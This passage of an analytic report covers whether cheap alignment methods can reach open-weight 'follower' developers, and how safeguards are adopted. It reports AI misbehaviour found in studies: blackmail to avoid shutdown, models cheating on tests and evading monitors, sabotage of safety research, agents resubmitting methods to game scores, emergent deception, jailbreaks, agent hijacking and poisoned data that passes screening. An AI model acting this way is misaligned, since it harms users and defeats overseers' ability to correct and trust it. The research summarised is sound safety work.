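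| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones and is also less work. Much of the difference remained after ordinary chat and safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The method also works late in training. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens gave a rate of 15.2% after chat training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. That last stage is about 1/550 of a run that took 20,000 H100 chip-hours, so it needs roughly 36 chip-hours, or about $110 at $3 an hour. Writing the documents would cost more. Someone modifying a downloaded base model could therefore use this method. It lowered average scores across seven standard tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

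A model that picks the good answer from two options may still act badly in a long task. Later experiments are also less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews. They trained Z.AI's 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the lowest price over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of those conflicts.

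In conversation, the spoiled model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the other model did, so a follower that checked its model by asking about its values would not have found the problem.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning, the documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller Google model. They also summarise OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which the benefits tended to disappear once the models had been trained to reason. A follower should probably add the documents anyway, since they cost so little, but they won't make up for careless data later in training.

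### Training on a published statement of intended behaviour

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a long description of how it should think and behave. (The constitution for Anthropic's classifiers is a separate document.) *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of training on Claude's constitution.

In the first, which is close to the method above, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

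The second uses conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude produced them in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into short sections.
2. Invent a situation for each section in which somebody needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's request.
4. Review the request and improve it.
5. Write an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
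6. Reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues compared this data with a more obvious approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test. About 30 million tokens of such examples reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The advice conversations did equally well with 3 million tokens. They also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, even though the user, rather than the AI, faces the temptation in them.

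This is promising for followers, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the conversations and learned from them. A developer with no access to a stronger model could have its own model do the same. It is less clear whether a model that understands the constitution poorly could do step 6 well. *Open Character Training* (2025) gives a recipe for open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The developer writes a constitution by hand, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then trains it on its own reflections about its character.

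Later training can undo alignment training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking those rules. When they rewarded harmful answers, the constitution slowed the model's shift toward giving them but didn't prevent it. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were similar.

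The constitution-trained models had also learned to rationalize harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, their reasoning beforehand included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. When training rewarded cheating on programming tasks, all the models learned to cheat, but monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating.

Developers often reward cheating by accident, for example when a programming task has tests that a model can pass by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, and they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that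 rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations improved dozens of measures, including some outside the subjects used for training. A follower with a little money for reinforcement learning should probably spend some of it on finding tasks with faulty scoring.

### Inoculation prompting

If a developer can't remove all the bad examples from its training data, it can change what the model learns from them. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Suppose some programming answers in a dataset pass their tests by cheating. The developer adds "pass the tests by any means, including cheating" to the prompts for those answers. The model then learns to cheat when asked, and the training does less to make it cheat in general. The developer leaves the instruction out in normal use.

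Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues' theory of why it works comes down to

change in normal use = k × (level after training − level the instruction already produces).

Both levels measure how often the model shows the behaviour when given the instruction, and k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time, and 90% of the training answers cheat. Without any instruction, training takes the model from 5% to 90%. Now suppose k is 0.5 and the instruction alone makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time. Training then adds only 10 points, and 5 of them carry over, so cheating in normal use rises from 5% to 10%. With a weaker instruction that makes the untrained model cheat only 10% of the time, training adds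 80 points and 40 carry over, so cheating in normal use rises to 45%.

The instruction therefore has to be effective before training starts. A developer can check this by trying several versions on the untrained model, which costs almost nothing. But an effective one can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. The best of ten versions told the model to play a villainous adviser.

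The behaviour also remains in the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. It behaved normally by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. A software firm could easily give its model that second instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of accidental triggers by adding the instruction only to examples that contain the bad behaviour and giving clean examples other prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses invented words as the label and applies the method earlier in training. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), inoculation has given only partial protection against cheating learned through reinforcement learning.

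Inoculation prompting is probably the cheapest method here, since it needs no extra training. It mainly requires someone to notice the bad behaviour in the data, so that they can write prompts that ask for it.

### Whether distillation passes on alignment

The evidence so far suggests that followers who train on a frontier model's answers can't rely on picking up its good behaviour along with its skills. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make smaller open models safer by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Attempts in various languages to get round o1-mini's refusals succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but their success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 8.3% after the training.

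Choosing a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the student's safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines a smaller detail that may also matter, the fixed text that surrounds each example.

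Distillation can work when safety is its main purpose. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from a version of itself, concentrating on the parts of the reasoning that determine whether it refuses. By step 200, the student was safer than its teacher. But when the researchers replaced the teacher with the improved student every 100 steps, the average reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

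Traits can also pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect Cloud and colleagues discovered and called *subliminal learning*. For example, if researchers give a teacher model a love of cats and have it write lists of numbers, a student trained on those numbers comes to love cats too. The effect depends on both models being built from the same base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that people who inspect such data for its meaning will find nothing wrong.

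A Chinese company's model doesn't share a starting point with Claude, so training it on Claude's answers should neither help nor harm it much this way. The risk is greater when a developer generates training data with its own earlier model, or when someone modifying an open model uses data from another version of it. If the model that generated the data had picked up a bad trait, even carefully screened data could pass it on.

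How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights. Even with LoRA, the effect was sensitive to the size of that set and the wording of the prompts. This is somewhat reassuring for large developers, but less so for modifiers with little money, who often use LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait from the trained weights of nearly every student model they tested. Anyone who holds a model's weights could try a similar method.

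### How careless training data causes harm

The mistakes described so far make alignment training less effective, but bad data can also make a model worse than it was before training. Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also began to deceive people and argue that AI should enslave humans. The paper calls this *emergent misalignment* because narrow training produced broad bad behaviour.

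A talk on the same work, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, describes the control experiments. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on the same insecure code produced basically none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. Inoculation prompting uses this second result.

A developer could make this kind of mistake in many subjects. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced it in smaller open models (*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*), and Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also found it after reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). If the hospital in the earlier examples fine-tuned its model on discharge letters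 containing a lot of bad advice, the model might behave worse on other subjects too.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by becoming bad in general or only at medicine. The general solution fits the data better and is more stable, so training reaches it first. Adding a penalty during training produced the narrow version, but a developer would have to know there was a problem before using the penalty.

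The consequences can extend to safety research. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an Anthropic model whose training taught it to cheat on programming tasks. When researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Screening training data offers only limited protection. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an AI instructed to write misaligning data, and allowed many attempts against a screening system, eventually produced data that passed. A careless developer is unlikely to create such data by accident but might download data that an attacker made. Adding clean data isn't a dependable remedy either, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found cases in which more clean examples strengthened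 the effect of a fixed number of poisoned ones. The documents about well-behaved AI used in *Alignment Pretraining* also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the data.

These tests are easy to misread. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed to become misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the usual scoring method had mislabeled several kinds of response as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates misalignment from loss of ability. Without such a test, a follower might discard a good dataset, or blame its data for misalignment when fine-tuning had only made the model less coherent.

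### AI agents as cheap alignment researchers

A follower may have nobody who can do this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and gaming a scoring rule. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

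Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

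share = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The researchers used a geometric mean to combine the shares from three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

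The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in Petri, the open auditing tool. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents had an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they could try about 150 methods, while the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas.

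The cost is low. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours. The chips would add $720 if each agent kept one busy the whole time at $3 an hour. The total is less than $1,700 for one failure and less than $17,000 for all ten, not counting the staff who set up and check the experiments. The arrangement also suits Shlegeris's ten people, because the training can happen after everyone else has finished with the model.

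The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used text that the target model had written. A follower could therefore reuse a successful method without a stronger model, but it might find it harder to search for new methods. Anthropic has released the system so that others can use it to align their own models, but Anthropic's commercial terms may prevent a competitor from running the system on Claude. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether agents based on open models would do as well.

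A follower would also have to supervise the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they had monitors and hidden tests, which a rushed team might skip.

### Large models and failures that are hard to measure

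There is some evidence that the results carry over to large models. Over a week, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten failures simultaneously in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In another test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the alignment score to 65% using about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Khursheed and colleagues saw a constitution fail.

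The results are much weaker evidence about failures that are hard to measure. An agent needs a score to optimise, and a new kind of failure has no benchmark. Relying on a single benchmark can also mislead, since methods that the agents developed against only one didn't generalise. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on scenarios like those in their test improved the test result without improving behaviour more broadly. For a follower, such training can be worse than doing nothing, because the test that would have found the failure may no longer detect it.

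Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The agents could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train. If each trial took three days, 150 trials would take 450 days, or 90 days with five running at once, which is three-quarters of a 4-month lag. Agents may therefore fix a follower's simple, familiar failures soon after someone writes a benchmark for them, while fixing failures that take days to appear may still depend on methods from the frontier.

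### A test of tolerance

Researchers usually report how well a method works when they carry it out themselves. People who choose methods for followers also need to know how quickly the benefit disappears when somebody does the work badly. A tolerance test would start from the complete method and make it worse in controlled ways:

| What to vary | Suggested settings |
|---|---|
| Budget | All the training examples, a third of them, a tenth |
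| Data quality | 0%, 0.5%, 2% and 5% of examples contradict the intended behaviour |
| Steps | Leave out each step in turn |
| Later training | None, ordinary tasks, tasks that accidentally reward cheating |

For a method with six steps, changing one thing at a time takes 14 versions, including the complete one. A fifteenth should combine several faults, since a careless developer will rarely make only one mistake. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* warns that models trained in the same way can differ a lot by chance and recommends training at least a couple for every setup. Training three models for each of the 15 versions would make 45. This would cost less than $100 if each took half an hour on one chip, though the later reinforcement learning and the safety tests would add to that. On a large model, it would make sense to repeat only the versions that did worst.

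The results could use the same measure as the audit of frontier-only assets, which is the share of the protection that remains. Kutasov and colleagues have published enough data to calculate this share for two of their six steps. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of tests without the advice conversations and in about 1% with the complete method. Without step 4, which improves the user's request, the rate was 2%, so the method kept (22 − 2) ÷ (22 − 1), or 95%, of its benefit. Without step 6, which rewrites the answer, the rate was 19%, and the method kept only 14%. Both steps ask Claude to revise a draft, so a team trying to save money might easily have cut step 6 instead of step 4.

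A method that tolerates mistakes can be a better choice than one that works better when followed exactly. Suppose method A removes 90% of a failure when a developer follows every step but only 20% when the developer skips one, while method B removes 70% and 60% in the same two cases. If half of all followers skip a step, A removes 55% on average and B removes 65%. Frontier developers, which can check every step, might still be right to prefer A.

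The test should measure what the model does in tasks it wasn't trained on, because Baines and colleagues' spoiled model still gave favourable answers about its charter. It should also include a version made by outsiders using only the published instructions, since these often leave out steps the method's inventors take without thinking. Small error rates deserve the most attention. In the trading experiment, the model's behaviour reversed when only 2% of the examples were bad, so a test that began at 5% would show that the method fails but not how clean the data has to be.

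## Checking whether followers use the methods they could afford

A safety method doesn't help a follower that never uses it, even if the method tolerates mistakes. When a follower's model lacks a safeguard, the developer may have been unable to add one or may have decided against it. A cheaper version would help only if the developer wanted the method but couldn't afford it.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

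The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in *dual-use* biology, which could be used for either medicine or weapons. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish running the cyber benchmark on it.

GLM-5.2 does refuse some harmful requests, and whether it refuses can depend on how openly a request states its purpose. CAISI sent it 30 single-message requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round refusals). CAISI also set ten exploit-building tasks, each up to 300 turns long, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

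Those ten tasks came from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A legitimate security researcher might want such an exploit too. GLM-5.2's training therefore seems to cover requests that sound criminal, but not dangerous work with no stated motive. If SaferAI's tasks didn't state a criminal purpose either, the two evaluators' results agree.

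In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.AI applies to its own service. That is the right way to test what a downloader gets, but it may understate how well Z.AI protects its own service.

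GLM-5.2 did better against *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that someone else's agent carries them out. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. It also withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. Z.AI may have worked harder on this protection because its customers want it. Hijacking harms the customer who runs the agent, whereas refusals mostly restrict what the customer can do.

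### Telling inability from choice

CAISI puts Z.AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Anthropic paid outside testers of its 2025 classifier prototype $95,000, which is 0.09% of Z.AI's revenue. Z.AI could probably have afforded such a programme even if running it cost ten times as much as the payments. Skilled testers and staff time may have been harder to find.

A failed attempt is better evidence of inability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI studied GLM-5.3's attempts to earn rewards by cheating and tried to prevent them. Irregular later told the released model not to output code it remembered from training, but Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Z.AI had wanted to fix this kind of fault, so it would probably welcome a better method.

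GLM-5.3's refusals are harder to interpret. On 14 August, Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Of these safeguards, only the training remains when someone downloads the weights. The released model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

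Poor training could explain both results. But Z.AI also said it designed the safeguards to permit authorised security testing, so some of the missing refusals may be deliberate. An evaluator could check by giving the model the same task twice, once with a criminal purpose and once as an authorised test. A model that refused only the criminal version would be following a policy, whereas one that accepted both probably had weak training or none.

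My reading of the evidence on Z.AI would be too confident if it assigned every gap a single cause,

 so the last column of this table gives only the likelier explanation:

| Measure | What happened | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly malicious requests | GLM-5.2 refused most | No large gap |
| Refusing exploit-building tasks | GLM-5.2 refused none | Choice, since refusals would also block defenders |
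| Publishing safeguard test results | None for GLM-5.2 | Choice |
| Preventing cheating | GLM-5.3 still cheated | Inability |
| Filtering requests to downloaded copies | Impossible for Z.AI | Inability |

### What the main developers publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy on severe risks. These policies set capability thresholds and describe the protections a model needs once it reaches them. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI are on the list, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI are not.

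The cost of writing a policy can't explain this, because METR (2025) has put a template in the public domain. Following the template costs more because it covers qualified evaluation teams, monitoring after release and independent assessors. A small company might reasonably hesitate to promise all that.

Some companies publish a policy and then disclose little about how they apply it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework, which doesn't commit Meta to disclose one. Moonshot isn't on METR's list, but it published a measurement of how removing security data changed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Such a measurement is more useful for judging a particular model than a general policy is. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although some of its staff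 later helped write one for open-weight developers.

Test scores also give a mixed picture. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives these results, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Model | Average of five tests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
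| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference between R1's average and GPT-5's. R1 scored at least 0.95 on each of the other four tests. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did as well as Google's closed model. The lowest scores came from Grok-4, a closed model from xAI, which is on METR's list. These models are old now, and the institute had no results for Z.AI's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

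Some followers' safeguards also seem to be improving. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* followed families of models for a year and found that the measured risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models in hacking, biology and chemistry rose at first and then fell. Since followers' models were becoming more capable, the fall probably reflects better safeguards. The analysis also found that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but only about as safe.

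China also has evaluators. The Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models for seven kinds of risk, including strategic deception, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using a framework it had written with Concordia AI. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment seven months later.

There is still little outside testing of safeguards. CAISI and AISI published results on Kimi K3's capabilities, which don't show how readily it refuses. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned a safety study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and all three did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. The study, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), says that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". A follower may therefore have safeguards that nobody has measured, or lack some that people assume it has.

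### How long adoption takes

A follower may not adopt a method as soon as it becomes affordable. If A is the delay between an affordable version and its use, the timing rule becomes

T + A ≤ L + H.

If the lag is 4 months and transfer takes 5 months, another 4 months of delay in adoption would raise the head start needed from 1 month to 5.

These are the dates for three practices:

| Practice | First public use or description | Adoption by an open-weight developer | Delay |
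|---|---|---|---|
| Giving trusted partners access first because of hacking risk | Anthropic, April 2026 | Z.AI, August 2026 | 4 months |
| Classifiers that apply plain-language rules | Anthropic, February 2025 | Mistral, summer 2026 | About 18 months |
| Company-wide safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | Meta and Amazon, February 2025 | 17 months |

Z.AI's case is the clearest because restricting access needs no new technology, so nearly all of the 4 months is adoption delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that Z.AI was, as far as Wagner knew, the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Z.AI adopted the restriction only partially, since it planned to publish the weights after about two weeks.

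The 18 months for classifiers include the time it took to make them cheap. Mistral released its classifier, Shieldstral, about 7 months after Anthropic published its low-cost design in January 2026. Shieldstral screens text and images, and Mistral says it matches models seven times its size. Anyone can download it, but whoever runs an open-weight model still has to switch it on.

A public promise with a deadline can speed up the adoption of safety frameworks, though not every company keeps it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Z.AI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and Amazon published theirs that month, but Z.AI released GLM-5.2 without a framework 16 months after the deadline.

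### Customers, investors and reputation

Some customers need a model that refuses less, as Hugging Face did during the attack in July. Customers who dislike one model's refusals can also switch to another developer's model. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. They disagree mainly about how quickly ordinary organisations can use what defenders learn. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, but each discovery protects a hospital only after someone fixes the flaw and the hospital installs the update. Papadatos's objection is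 strongest for organisations that are slow to update.

Investors may also reward capability more than caution. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that by late June, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, Z.AI's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing. They fell 3.6% on the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and its delayed release. A one-day fall could have many causes, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

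Reputation gives followers a reason to be more careful. Z.AI wants business from Western developers, and Axios reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A visible delay might reassure both customers and regulators. Reputation may be a weaker reason to adopt safeguards that neither group can easily check.

### Laws that leave some followers out

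California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the $500 million threshold. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

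Z.AI's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the $500 million threshold. CAISI says the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach $210 million in 2026 and $420 million in 2027, and pass the threshold in 2028. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba are already far above the threshold.

The computing threshold can also miss followers, because training gets more efficient over time. A frontier developer might need more than 10²⁶ operations to build a dangerous model, and a follower might build an equally capable one a few months later with fewer than 10²⁶. The follower would then have fewer legal obligations, even though its model would be no safer. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but applying it would require testing each model.

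Other Western rules on open models are mostly voluntary. The Next Web reports that a White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently doesn't cover open ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues say the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on explaining risks to people who will build on their models. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025.

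China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) are binding and apply to open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford likewise told TechCrunch that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Chinese developers therefore already have practice at controlling what their models say. Much of that skill would apply to questions about weapons, so a change in the rules might achieve more than a cheaper safety method.

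In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for serious risks. Like the Seoul promises, these are voluntary and depend on the companies' willingness to keep them.

### When a close follower cuts corners

A follower's distance from the leader may also affect how careful it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race between two states to be first to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. Using the more capable version improves a state's chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

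A simplified example shows why distance matters. Suppose that winning is worth 100 points more to a state than losing, and that a disaster would cost it 200 points. Cutting corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, for an expected cost of 20 points. The benefit depends on the state's position:

| Position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it cuts corners | Expected benefit |
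|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Slightly behind | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Far behind | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

Only the state slightly behind gains more than 20 points, so only that state cuts corners. The result also depends on how badly each side wants to stop the other from winning, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. If winning were worth only 50 points more than losing, the benefits would halve and even the state slightly behind would be careful. In their full model, too, a capable laggard cuts corners only if enmity is high enough. If enmity is lower, the shared risk is lower while the laggard is behind than after it catches up.

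Open-weight developers don't fit all of these assumptions. There are many of them, they are companies, and one that comes second can still sell its model, which weakens the motive to cut corners. But most of the harm from a misused model falls on people other than its developer. If the developer in the example bore only a quarter of the harm from a disaster, its expected loss would fall to 5 points, and it would cut corners even when level with its rival.

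The model also assumes that safety reduces the chance of winning. This assumption fits measures that delay a release or make an AI refuse paying customers, but not protection against hijacking, which makes a product more attractive. Followers are therefore likely to adopt protections against hijacking more readily than refusals, as Z.AI seems to have done with GLM-5.2.

Too few followers are comparable to test the effect of distance from the frontier. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in hacking skills by about 4 months and its GLM-5.3 by 4 to 5 months, but Z.AI publicly delayed only GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. GLM-5.3's greater hacking ability is a more likely explanation for the delay than its distance from the frontier.

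If the theory does apply, policies that lengthen the lag could have opposite effects on different followers. Chip controls would reduce a developer's incentive to take risks if they pushed it from slightly behind to far behind, but increase that incentive if they pushed it from level to slightly behind. Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can sometimes raise the total risk, because a state may then use a version it would otherwise have avoided. An open-weight developer might similarly respond to a modest new safeguard by publishing a model it would have kept private. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the total risk, so a safeguard that stops most attacks is less likely to increase it than one that stops a few.

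## Deciding which followers need their own methods, case by case

A funder who has estimated the lag, the transfer time and a follower's willingness to adopt still has to choose between the two strategies. The main arguments for each apply much better to some dangers than to others.

### Arguments for working at the frontier first

The biggest spenders reach each capability first, as Pilz and colleagues explain, so new dangers tend to appear first at the frontier. A researcher who works only with followers' models will usually encounter them months later.

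Strong models also help solve safety problems. Agents running on a frontier model have already found fixes for ten known alignment failures in small open models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could contract leading developers to build defences with their best models. Strong models help less with problems that nobody can measure.

Leaders may also be able to protect everyone else. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and prepare a response. He expects the defenders to keep the advantage after that. Some AI control researchers add that aligned models could compete with misaligned ones for resources and do safety research.

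All this assumes that the leader is aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI. That is a reason to spend alignment money at the frontier, since a six-month lead would protect nobody if the leader were misaligned.

The argument is stronger for AI takeover than for misuse. An AI system trying to take over would probably need a lot of computing power, and the leading companies have far more of it than most people who run downloaded models. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen and some help with failed experiments needs very little computing power.

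Defenders also need time to use what the leaders give them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company that gives selected defenders a model before releasing it to the public. The head start helps only if the defenders deploy their protection before attackers get a similar model elsewhere and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the time until public release. Under Commey's assumptions,

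chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)].

In Commey's baseline, attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95 per year). If τ is the lag, the chances are:

| Average time defenders need | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
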